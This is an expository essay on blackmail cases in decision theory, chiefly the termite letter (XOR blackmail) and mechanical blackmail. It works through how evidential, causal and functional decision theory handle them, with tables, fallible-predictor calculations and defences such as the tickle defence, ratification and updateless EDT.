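# Blackmail cases in decision theory and whether they reveal a defect in agents that pay

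## The decision theories under test and two kinds of blackmail case

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results are uncertain. Blackmail cases are invented problems that decision theorists use to compare rival accounts of rational choice. In each, someone who can predict the agent's reply sends a message asking for money, and the agent must pay or refuse. Agents who follow certain well-known theories pay, which makes them look easy to exploit. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a defect in the agents or an oddity of the cases. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, lists one blackmail case alongside Newcomb's problem, the most famous puzzle about a predictor, and finds no consensus on which theory handles such problems correctly.

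### Expected utility and three ways to compute it

Under each of the theories being tested, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and in the blackmail cases one dollar counts as one unit. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief.

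Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

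The theories agree about the student because studying helps cause passing. But when an act and an outcome are correlated for some other reason, "how probable the outcome is if the agent performs the act" has more than one reading. Causal theorists take the outcome's dependence on the act to be causal rather than merely evidential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In the formulas below, a is an act, o is an outcome, U(o) is its utility, and x is whatever the agent has observed before choosing. P is a probability, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ means "sum over all outcomes".

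Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. She supposes that she has learned she performs the act, revises her other beliefs accordingly, and averages from there:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act that causes the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

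The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting the act to a from outside. Everything causally downstream of the act changes with it, and everything else keeps the probability it had. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference between learning of an act and setting it with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer.

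Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper to propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows it chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(D(x) = a)) · U(o)

Here D(x) is the output of her procedure on the input x. They imagine two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. They argue that a good predictor's accurate model of how the agent decides is like a second calculator. So when the agent imagines choosing differently, she should imagine a different prediction too, even though her choice sends no signal back to the predictor. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarize this as "Intervene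 on the algorithm, not on the action."

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, distinguish the theories by how they treat facts upstream and downstream of the choice. An EDT agent lets her act change her opinion of the upstream facts. CDT and FDT agents do not, but an FDT agent locates the choice in her decision procedure rather than her physical act, so other people's predictions of her are downstream.

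*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains how an agent could get these probabilities for two of the theories. For EDT, the agent can watch similar agents facing the same decision and record how they fare. For CDT, it can run a randomised trial that assigns acts to such agents in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. For FDT, nobody yet knows how to get the probabilities, even in principle, because FDT's formula requires a theory of what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give.

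Schwarz criticises this gap in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so an agent who supposes one could conclude whatever she liked. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general account. They start each calculation from a diagram of what depends on what, which they draw by judgement. This is a serious limitation for a general theory of choice, but it matters less for the blackmail cases, where their diagrams are simple and it is fairly clear what an FDT agent would do.

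### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented this puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and set up the boxes. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

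| Theory | Chance of the million if she takes one box | Chance of the million if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT | p | p | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

The $11,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000. In the CDT row, p is the probability the agent assigns to the box being full. Her choice cannot affect whether it is full, so taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher for every value of p.

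The EDT and FDT agents calculate the same values for different reasons. The EDT agent treats taking one box as evidence that the million is there, while the FDT agent treats the prediction as varying with the output of her decision procedure. With these payoffs, both would still assign a higher value to taking one box if the predictor were less accurate, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

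Many philosophers favor taking one box because people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Others favor taking both because a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise it whether the box was full or empty. The two sides have disagreed for 57 years. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a moderately good predictor could exist today, working from statistical patterns, and that a person facing one should take both boxes. Neal argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. The person could not tell whether she was the simulation, so even a CDT agent would have a reason to take one box. This last step relies on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which an accurate enough simulation of a person is itself conscious.

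### Judging an act and judging a policy

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without having seen anything that reveals the prediction, but in a blackmail case she has already received the demand and can infer something from its arrival about what the sender predicted. Decision theorists disagree about what she should do with that information. She can evaluate each act given the information, or she can evaluate policies as they looked before the demand arrived. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation, such as "refuse if a demand arrives".

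A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how much the two can differ. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if he predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. If she sees the million, the act of taking both boxes brings her $1,001,000, and the act of taking only the second brings her $1,000,000. EDT and CDT agents both take the two boxes, since the EDT agent can already see what the second box contains and her act gives her no further evidence about it.

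Judged beforehand, with the predictor again 99% accurate, the policy "Take both whatever I see" has an expected value of $11,000, because the second box will nearly always be empty. "Take only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty" has an expected value of $990,010. An EDT or CDT agent who could bind herself in advance would choose the second policy, but without the binding she would break it if she saw that the second box was full.

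Updateless choice means choosing the policy that looked best before any observation was made, and then following it. MacDermott and colleagues show that this requires the agent to change the usual calculation in two ways, by comparing policies instead of acts and by no longer conditioning on what she has seen. An agent who compares policies but still conditions on seeing the full box will take both boxes. Updateless choice doesn't require FDT. EDT and CDT also have updateless versions, and agents who follow them leave the $1,000 behind. Below, "EDT" and "CDT" mean the ordinary versions, which condition on the observation.

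FDT is in effect updateless. Its formula uses the observation x only inside D(x), to specify which output the agent is setting, and does not condition on x. An FDT agent who has received a blackmail letter can therefore still give weight to a world in which the letter never came.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, offer a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who does so loses nothing, because she can always pick the policy that responds to each observation exactly as a conditioning agent would, while a conditioning agent cannot always copy her. The argument is sound if one measures gains and losses from before the observation, which critics refuse to do. In Schwarz's view, once the demand has arrived, the agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed, and the fact that a different sort of person would probably not have received the demand is irrelevant.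 He adds that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

### Where the two blackmail cases came from

Soares and Fallenstein's paper also introduced the blackmail cases. They wrote it as a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and re-released it in 2015, the date later papers cite. They wanted a formal account of the best available decision, as groundwork for designing reliable AI systems, and argued that neither EDT nor CDT supplies one. To support this, they built a case against each theory. In both cases, a researcher who has read the source code of an automated stock trader demands $100 million from it. "Evidential Blackmail", the case against EDT, involves a scandal that may be about to hit a company the trader has invested in. "Counterfactual Blackmail", the case against CDT, involves a virus the researcher has written to crash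 the market.

Critics of EDT already had a standard example, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent gives up smoking anyway, because not smoking is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. The philosopher David Lewis called this managing the news, meaning acting to get good evidence about a fact that the act cannot change. But the example requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and defenders of EDT have a reply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares eventually advised philosophers to abandon it. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that Newcomb's problem doesn't support Lewis's charge any better, since FDT agents also take one box and they don't manage the news. Critics therefore had reason to want a case in which only EDT agents make the choice being criticized.

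The termite letter, often called XOR blackmail after the logical term for "exactly one of two", is a version of Evidential Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. EDT agents pay, while CDT and FDT agents refuse.

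Mechanical blackmail is Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the other case. The blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing him and his victim $1,000,000 each, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program once it is running, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. In the original version, his predictions are perfect. EDT and CDT agents pay, and FDT agents refuse.

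These situations are all called "blackmail" but have little else in common. Three questions, worth asking of any such case, show how they differ.

If the sender doesn't create the harm, it is doubtful that he is threatening anyone. Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" for this reason in *termite dilemma*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. In his version, the sender says he did not put the termites in the building, and an owner who was never going to pay gets a free warning about them.

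The two kinds of blackmail case differ in whether the sender decides to make a demand by predicting the reply. An agent's disposition to refuse can prevent the demand only if the sender predicts the refusal.

Once the demand has arrived, a CDT agent bases her decision only on whether her reply can still affect the harm. She pays if it can, and refuses otherwise, which is why she responds differently in the two cases.

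| Question | Termite letter | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender create the harm? | No. The house has termites or not before he writes. | Yes. He wrote the program and he starts it. |
| Does the sender's move depend on a prediction of the reply? | Yes, together with the state of the house. | Yes. He starts the program only if he predicts payment. |
| Can the reply still change the outcome once the demand has arrived? | No. Paying leaves the house as it was. | Yes. Paying stops the program. |

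## Working through the termite letter

The termite letter is the easier of the two cases to calculate, because the homeowner's decision after reading it can't affect whether her house has termites. The predictor first finds out whether it does, then drafts his letter and forecasts what she would do if she received it. He follows the rule stated in the letter, which is to send it only if the house is sound and she would pay the $1,000, or it has termites and she would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that his forecasts are always correct and that the homeowner knows he is honest, so she can rely on what the letter says.

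The predictor forecasts how a homeowner would respond to a letter she may never receive, so it helps to sort homeowners by that response. A payer is a homeowner who would pay if she received the letter, and a refuser is one who would not. These labels apply even to homeowners who never receive it.

### Who receives the letter

The letter may or may not arrive, and the house may or may not have termites, which makes four combinations. Under the predictor's rule, two of these are possible for an agent that pays and the other two for an agent that refuses.

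| Situation | Payer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | Cannot happen | Loses $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | Loses $1,000 | Cannot happen |
| No letter, termites | Loses $1,000,000 | Cannot happen |
| No letter, no termites | Cannot happen | Loses nothing |

A payer gets the letter only when her house has no termites, and a refuser gets it only when hers does. If they know that the predictor is at work, both can tell whether they have termites from whether the letter comes. The payer spends $1,000 when it comes, while the refuser gets the same information for free. The damage in this case is fixed at $1,000,000, so the warning doesn't save the refuser anything, though with a real house an early warning might be useful.

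The sender earns nothing by writing to people who never pay. He might still do it, since a few accurate warnings to them would help convince everyone else that he is honest.

### The verdicts once the letter has come

An EDT agent who has received the letter treats each possible reply as evidence about the house. If she pays, she must be in the second row of the table, where there are no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she must be in the first row, where there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. She pays because the first loss is smaller. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that this standard calculation changes if she might be a simulation run by the predictor.

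Neither of the EDT agent's figures depends on how likely termites seemed before the letter arrived. She would pay just as readily whether she had half believed the rumour or thought it almost certainly false. She would also pay any sum below $1,000,000.

A CDT agent uses a causal diagram to work out what her reply would change. The state of the house affects whether the predictor writes, and his letter affects her reply. Changing her reply would not change the house, because the house comes earlier in the diagram. If q is the probability she now gives to termites, she expects to lose $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 × q by refusing, so refusing is $1,000 better whatever q is. An agent who knows that she is a refuser will set q at 100% when she opens the letter, but she still won't pay, because paying would raise her loss to $1,001,000.

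An FDT agent also refuses, but her calculation is different. She imagines setting her decision procedure's output for the case in which the letter comes. The predictor's forecast changes with that output, and so does whether he sends the letter, but the state of the house stays the same. She doesn't condition on having received the letter, so she uses the probability of termites from before it came, say 10%. If her procedure's output is "pay", there is a 10% chance that she has termites, gets no letter and loses $1,000,000, and a 90% chance that she has no termites, gets the letter and loses $1,000. Her expected loss is $100,900. If the output is "refuse", she has a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000 and otherwise loses nothing, so her expected loss is $100,000.

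Soares and Levinstein give a looser version of this reasoning. Their FDT agent includes in her calculation the possibility that she has termites and pays, losing $1,001,000, although an infallible predictor would never have sent her the letter in that case. If the prior probability of termites is 10%, removing this possibility reduces the advantage of refusing from $1,000 to $900, so refusing is still better.

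Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the two agents who refuse by asking each, after she has refused and found termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been another $1,000 poorer. She is imagining that a predictor who is never wrong would have been wrong about her. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would never have written to her. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the CDT agent's answer as a hint of why she goes wrong in other cases. It does her no harm here, since she has termites on either answer.

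### Paying as a policy

The FDT agent's two figures are also the expected losses of the two policies before any letter arrives. If p is the prior probability of termites, a payer expects to lose $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), and a refuser expects to lose $1,000,000 × p. Termites cost both the same on average, but the payer also loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound, so refusing is the better policy for any prior below 100%.

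An EDT agent would agree with this if someone asked her before the letter came. *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023), a set of lecture notes, works through a version in which termites cost 100, the sender demands 10, and the prior is again 10%. The agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to be a payer or a refuser. Given only that she is a payer, her expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and given only that she is a refuser, it is 10. Once she knows that the letter has come, her loss is 10 if she is a payer and 100 if she is a refuser. Both comparisons use EDT's formula, but the order reverses because the second also conditions on the letter.

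Paying costs $900, which looks like a small waste next to a million-dollar repair. The original case, Evidential Blackmail, is much harsher. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an automated stock trader that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force out a company's chief executive and cost the trader $150 million. A researcher who can predict the trader perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then uses the same rule as in the termite letter to decide whether to demand $100 million.

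If the trader follows EDT, it compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. As a policy this is terrible:

| Policy | Expected loss from the scandal | Expected payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4% × $150 million = $0.6 million | 99.6% × $100 million = $99.6 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | $0.6 million | Nothing | $0.6 million |

Before the message came, the trader's expected loss from the scandal was only $600,000. The trader then pays $100 million in response to a message that a paying trader receives only when there is no scandal. Anyone who could make such predictions could collect the money from such a trader 249 times out of 250.

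### How the letter connects the reply to the house

Before the letter comes, knowing whether a homeowner is a payer gives no information about whether she has termites, but afterwards it is enough to tell. This new connection may seem odd, because nothing has happened to the house in between.

A simpler case works the same way. Two people in separate rooms each toss a fair coin, and a third person, who can see both coins, phones you only if exactly one has landed heads. Before the call, neither coin is evidence about the other. The call rules out the cases in which the coins match, so you can then look at the first coin and know how the second one landed. But turning the first coin over wouldn't change the second.

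The letter is likewise a joint effect of the termites and the predicted reply, so the homeowners who receive it are a selected sample. Suppose that 1,000 homeowners have heard a rumour of termites, that half are payers and half refusers, and that 10% of the houses in each half have termites. The predictor writes to the 450 payers whose houses are sound and to the 50 refusers who have termites. Among these 500 recipients, the payers have no termites and lose $1,000 each, while the refusers all have termites and lose $1,000,000 each. Among all 1,000 homeowners, 10% of each group have termites, and the average loss is $100,900 for payers and $100,000 for refusers.

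This matters when an EDT agent estimates her probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that she could watch similar agents who face the same decision. But only the 500 people with letters face this decision, so she would be studying the selected sample. A CDT agent's randomised trial would avoid the problem. An experimenter would wait until the letters had arrived, then make some recipients pay and others refuse, at random and in a way that the predictor hadn't foreseen. Termites would then be equally common in both groups.

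The EDT agent is right that recipients who pay have no termites, and she would be right to bet on it. Her critics object to her using that fact as a reason to pay. Soares and Levinstein call the correlation spurious, meaning that whether the house has termites doesn't depend on her reply, and they think cases like this one are fatal to EDT. They admit that some readers will still feel tempted to pay.

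I find the temptation hardest to defend in the case of an agent who knows herself well.

Suppose that an EDT agent is 99% sure that she will pay, and that she put the chance of termites at 10% before the letter arrived. By Bayes' rule, her probability of termites should be about 0.11% once she opens it. She is almost certain that her house is sound, but she sends $1,000 anyway because she judges refusing by what it would reveal, and refusing would prove that she has termites.

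### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Some people suspect that the perfect predictor causes the trouble. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent who has this worry. The correspondent points out that if someone holds the letter and pays, either her house is sound or the predictor was wrong. The payer therefore seems able to change the state of her house by paying. Never paying would then be the best strategy as judged beforehand, but paying would be best as judged with the letter in hand.

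Soares denies the second half. In his view, the homeowner's choice determines which pair of situations is possible, the payer's or the refuser's. Termites are equally likely in both, so she controls only when the letter comes. By paying, she spends $1,000 to make sure it comes only when there are no termites, which is worth nothing to her.

Soares's account of what refusing achieves is stranger. Before writing, the predictor has to imagine the homeowner in a sound house with the letter in her hand, and ask what she would do. If she would refuse, the letter would be false, and because the predictor is honest, he can't send it. So her readiness to refuse in that imagined situation prevents it from happening. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where one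 starts from the last move and works out what the players would do at points that rational players would never reach.

Soares also gives a smaller example, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she will then need a $1,000 hospital visit. She is also told that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and the statement comes true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 even when no ray has hit her, so the statement is false of her. Soares concludes that one can control an EDT agent by telling her things about herself. The sender of the termite letter does much the same with a statement about her reply and the state of her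 house, and she pays because of what the statement implies.

One can reject this way of talking and still refuse to pay. The correspondent also argues that FDT is the best procedure to have before the news arrives, but that someone who has already received it should do whatever is best for her from then on, as CDT recommends. That disagreement matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but not here, because CDT also recommends refusing.

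### A predictor who makes mistakes

Soares tells his correspondent that the case works just as well if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if termites cost far more than the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the calculation, which takes a few lines of Bayes' rule, as an exercise.

Let a be the predictor's accuracy, the same for payers and refusers and unaffected by the state of the house. He still knows for certain whether there are termites, but he may now be wrong about the reply, so he can honestly tell the homeowner only what he has predicted. A payer with termites gets a letter only if he mistakes her for a refuser, which has a probability of 1 − a. A payer without termites gets one if he predicts her correctly, which has a probability of a. For refusers the two probabilities change places. With p again standing for the prior probability of termites,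 this gives:

P(termites | pay, letter) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

P(termites | refuse, letter) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

An EDT agent pays if the second probability exceeds the first by more than the demand divided by the damage. For the termite letter that is $1,000 / $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. With a prior of 10%, the results are:

| Accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | EDT's expected loss from paying | EDT's expected loss from refusing | Cost of the policy of paying |
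|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $900 |
| 99% | 0.11% | 91.67% | $2,121 | $916,667 | $892 |
| 51% | 9.65% | 10.37% | $97,457 | $103,659 | $508 |
| 50.14% | 9.95% | 10.05% | $100,497 | $100,505 | $501 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | $101,000 | $100,000 | $500 |

The last column shows how much a payer's expected loss exceeds a refuser's before any letter comes. It equals $1,000 times the chance that a payer gets a letter, so it is positive at every level of accuracy. CDT and FDT agents refuse at all of these levels.

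The EDT agent pays unless the predictor's accuracy is below about 50.14%. When the demand is this small compared with the damage, the break-even accuracy exceeds 50% by roughly demand / (8 × p × (1 − p) × damage). Here that is 0.001 / 0.72, or about 0.14 percentage points.

So the termite letter doesn't need even a good predictor, but the original case needs a nearly perfect one. The researcher demands two thirds of what the scandal would cost, and the trader began by thinking a scandal very unlikely, so the message has to be extremely strong evidence before an EDT trader will pay. By the same formulas, the break-even accuracy is about 99.8%. If the researcher were right 99% of the time, the trader would expect to lose about $43 million by refusing and just over $100 million by paying, so it would refuse.

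### Whether to call it blackmail

Yudkowsky prefers the name "termite dilemma" to "XOR blackmail" because the sender of the letter isn't threatening anyone. Some people who like the old name reply that it describes the recipient's mistake. She pays as though the sender had threatened to fill her house with termites unless she did, and the puzzle is to explain what is wrong with reading the letter that way. The old name is also easy to remember, and a new one would make the older discussions harder to find. Others object to "blackmail" because they think the word properly means a threat to reveal a secret. They have suggested "XOR extortion" and "XOR demand", but neither has caught on.

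The word "blackmail" can affect how people judge EDT. A commenter on the LessWrong post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that blackmail is "in essence a violent attack", and that losing to an attacker doesn't show that the victim's decision theory is bad. Attackers who hated CDT agents could make them poorer too. The commenter adds that real people often give in to blackmail, for instance when criminals lock their files with ransomware, and think they are better off for having paid.

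Neither point fits the termite letter well. An attacker harms people who resist him, whereas this sender does nothing to a refuser except occasionally warn her about termites. A company that pays a ransom may get its files back, but paying the $1,000 doesn't affect whether the homeowner has termites.

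## Checking whether an evidential decision theorist can avoid or defend paying

A defender of EDT can argue that an EDT agent who reasons properly would refuse to pay in response to the termite letter, or she can accept that the agent pays and argue that paying is right. Philosophers developed most of the arguments she would use before the letter was devised, for the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, and an argument that succeeds in those cases may fail against the termite letter.

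### The tickle defence

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, the lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without it get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. Suppose 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. A smoker then has a 10.8% chance of avoiding cancer and a non-smoker has an 89.2% chance, so an EDT agent values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000. She refrains, although smoking would do her no harm.

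The philosopher Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s that this agent is ignoring what she knows about herself. As Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains, Eells held that a lesion could influence a deliberate choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires has therefore already noticed whatever the lesion does to her. If T is a complete description of them, then

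P(lesion | she smokes, T) = P(lesion | she refrains, T)

This is because, among people with exactly the same beliefs and desires, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it. Her craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Suppose 90% of the people who share her craving have the lesion. She then has a 10.8% chance of avoiding cancer whether or not she smokes, so she values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $108,000, and she smokes. Philosophers say that her self-knowledge "screens off" the act from the lesion. The name "tickle defence" comes from a thought experiment in which someone facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the million is in the box.

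Eells also applied this defence to Newcomb's problem, where it leads an EDT agent to take both boxes. So an evidentialist who likes EDT because its followers leave with a million can't accept the defence in full. The defence also assumes that the hidden cause doesn't interfere with how the agent gets from her beliefs and desires to a decision. Eells thought that an agent could treat any such influence as too small to matter.

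Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence deals with the smoking lesion. They add that the example is unfair to EDT, since in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. But they say the defence doesn't help with the termite letter, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

### What the predictor tracks

Whether they are right depends on what the predictor is forecasting. The letter is about whether the homeowner will pay, so the natural assumption is that he forecasts the payment itself. In that case, even if she lists all her beliefs and desires and notices a strong inclination to pay, the letter is still true, which rules out her paying while the house has termites. The chance of termites is still 0% if she pays and 100% if she refuses. Learning about her state of mind can't screen off the connection between paying and termites,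 because that connection depends on the payment itself.

The one exception is when she is completely certain that she will refuse. She then gives paying a probability of zero, so "the chance of termites given that I pay" is undefined. Refusing is the only act EDT's formula can evaluate, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this helps, and they cite the philosopher James Joyce for the point that a theory of rational choice can't depend on someone else working out the best act and persuading the agent that she will choose it.

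The tickle defence works as Eells intended if the predictor instead reads only a disposition that the homeowner can detect too. Suppose he uses a personality test whose results she has seen. He writes if the house is sound and the test marks her as a payer, or if the house has termites and the test marks her as a refuser. When the letter comes, a homeowner who knows that she tested as a payer can infer that her house is sound, and one who knows that she tested as a refuser can infer that she has termites. Paying would give neither of them further evidence about the house, so both keep their $1,000.

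But this defence works by making the predictor wrong. The woman who tested as a payer has received a letter that is true only if she pays or has termites, but she doesn't pay and has no termites. A competent predictor would have foreseen that an EDT agent who knows this much about herself refuses whatever her test result. The researcher in the original stock-trading case has the trader's source code, so he can predict the effects of any introspection the trader does. The defence therefore protects an EDT agent against a less capable predictor than the one in the literature.

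The intermediate cases that arise with a fallible predictor don't support the defence either. Take a homeowner who tests as a payer and thought termites 10% likely before the letter arrived. If the predictor used only the test, he would be equally likely to forecast payment whether or not she went on to pay. Suppose he also has a faint sense of when such people change their minds, so that he forecasts payment for 99% of those who pay and 98% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of termites after the letter is 0.11% if she pays and 0.23% if she refuses. She expects to lose $2,121 by paying and $2,262 by refusing, so she pays. Because the demand is so small compared with the damage, she will refuse only if her self-knowledge removes nearly all of the correlation between her choice and his forecast.

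### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, tried another repair. He proposed that an agent should choose only a "ratifiable" act, meaning one she would still prefer once she had decided on it. Khan describes this as maximizing news value as the agent expects to estimate it after deciding, rather than as she estimates it now.

The test assumes that someone can decide on one act and perform another. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box might still take both through a slip or a last-second impulse. If the predictor forecast her decision, that decision is already excellent evidence that the million is there, and taking both boxes would bring her another $1,000, so taking one box isn't ratifiable. Taking both boxes is ratifiable because someone who has decided to do so expects the opaque box to be empty and would only lose $1,000 by leaving the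 other box behind.

For the termite letter the result again depends on what the predictor forecasts:

| What he forecasts | If she has decided to pay | If she has decided to refuse | Ratifiable act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment itself | Paying loses $1,000, refusing loses $1,000,000 | Paying loses $1,000, refusing loses $1,000,000 | Paying |
| Her decision | Paying loses $1,000, refusing loses nothing | Paying loses $1,001,000, refusing loses $1,000,000 | Refusing |

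In the top row, the homeowner's decision makes no difference, because the letter connects termites to what she does rather than to what she decides. Even if she had firmly decided to refuse, she would be glad to find herself writing the check. Jeffrey's test therefore makes paying the only acceptable act. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that she pays even if she knows she is going to pay.

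In the bottom row, the test gives the answer Jeffrey would have wanted. An evidentialist could defend that row by arguing that nobody can forecast a slip of the hand, but then the predictor would sometimes be wrong about payments, and the case assumes that he never is. If slips are impossible, agents always do what they decide to do, so the test has nothing to compare.

Requiring acts to be ratifiable also causes trouble in other problems. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a woman will be in tomorrow and will look for her there. Once she decides on either city, she would rather be in the other, so neither choice is ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein reject ratifiability requirements mainly because such requirements sometimes forbid every act.

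Later writers replaced Jeffrey's single test with a model of deliberation. In Brian Skyrms's version, the agent starts with some probability of choosing each act, and an act's probability rises while it has the higher expected utility. Her changing opinion about what she will do is new evidence, which she uses to recalculate the expected utilities. Simon Huttegger added a process by which deliberation gives her the self-knowledge that Eells had assumed. Khan shows that Huttegger's agent always ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but that in a version of Death in Damascus her choice depends on exactly how the self-knowledge builds up.

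Skyrms's process does not stop an EDT agent from paying for the termite letter. If the predictor is perfect, she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, however likely she thinks she is to pay, so deliberation only moves her closer to paying. Huttegger's addition would help if it led her to treat payment and termites as unrelated, but that would be a mistake, because they are related given that what the letter says about her payment is true.

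### Updateless EDT

An evidentialist can get the agent to refuse by adopting updateless EDT, which still uses conditional probabilities but has her compare policies using her probabilities from before the letter came. At that point, being a payer isn't evidence about termites, so she has no evidential reason to pay. If the prior probability of termites is 10%, refusing saves her $900 on average.

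In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski (2017) says the termite letter had long seemed the main effective argument for preferring CDT to EDT, since the smoking lesion is badly posed and Newcomb's problem counts against CDT. But updateless EDT also refuses to pay, and Demski thinks there are good reasons to adopt updateless choice whichever theory one starts with. If so, the letter gives no reason to favor CDT over EDT.

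That conclusion holds for people who already accept updateless choice. Someone who rejects it, as Schwarz does, must still compare an ordinary EDT agent who pays with an ordinary CDT agent who doesn't, and the letter counts in favor of CDT. The CDT agent also refuses without changing standpoint.

I doubt that updateless EDT rescues the theory its defenders started with. A large part of EDT's appeal is that it judges each act by what the agent should expect to happen if she performs it, given everything she knows. A homeowner who is holding the letter and knows that she is a refuser knows that she has termites, but if she follows updateless EDT, she still calculates with the 10% probability she assigned yesterday. She also leaves $1,000 behind in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an ordinary EDT agent takes it. Updateless EDT does keep one important part of EDT,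 since it lets correlations guide the comparison of policies, but I would call it a replacement.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests instead treating such recommendations as the result of a consideration from outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. An evidentialist could then refuse to pay because her earlier self would have wanted her to refuse, while keeping ordinary EDT as her account of rational choice. This may make refusing easier to accept, but it gives her a reason to override EDT's verdict on the letter rather than a defense of that verdict.

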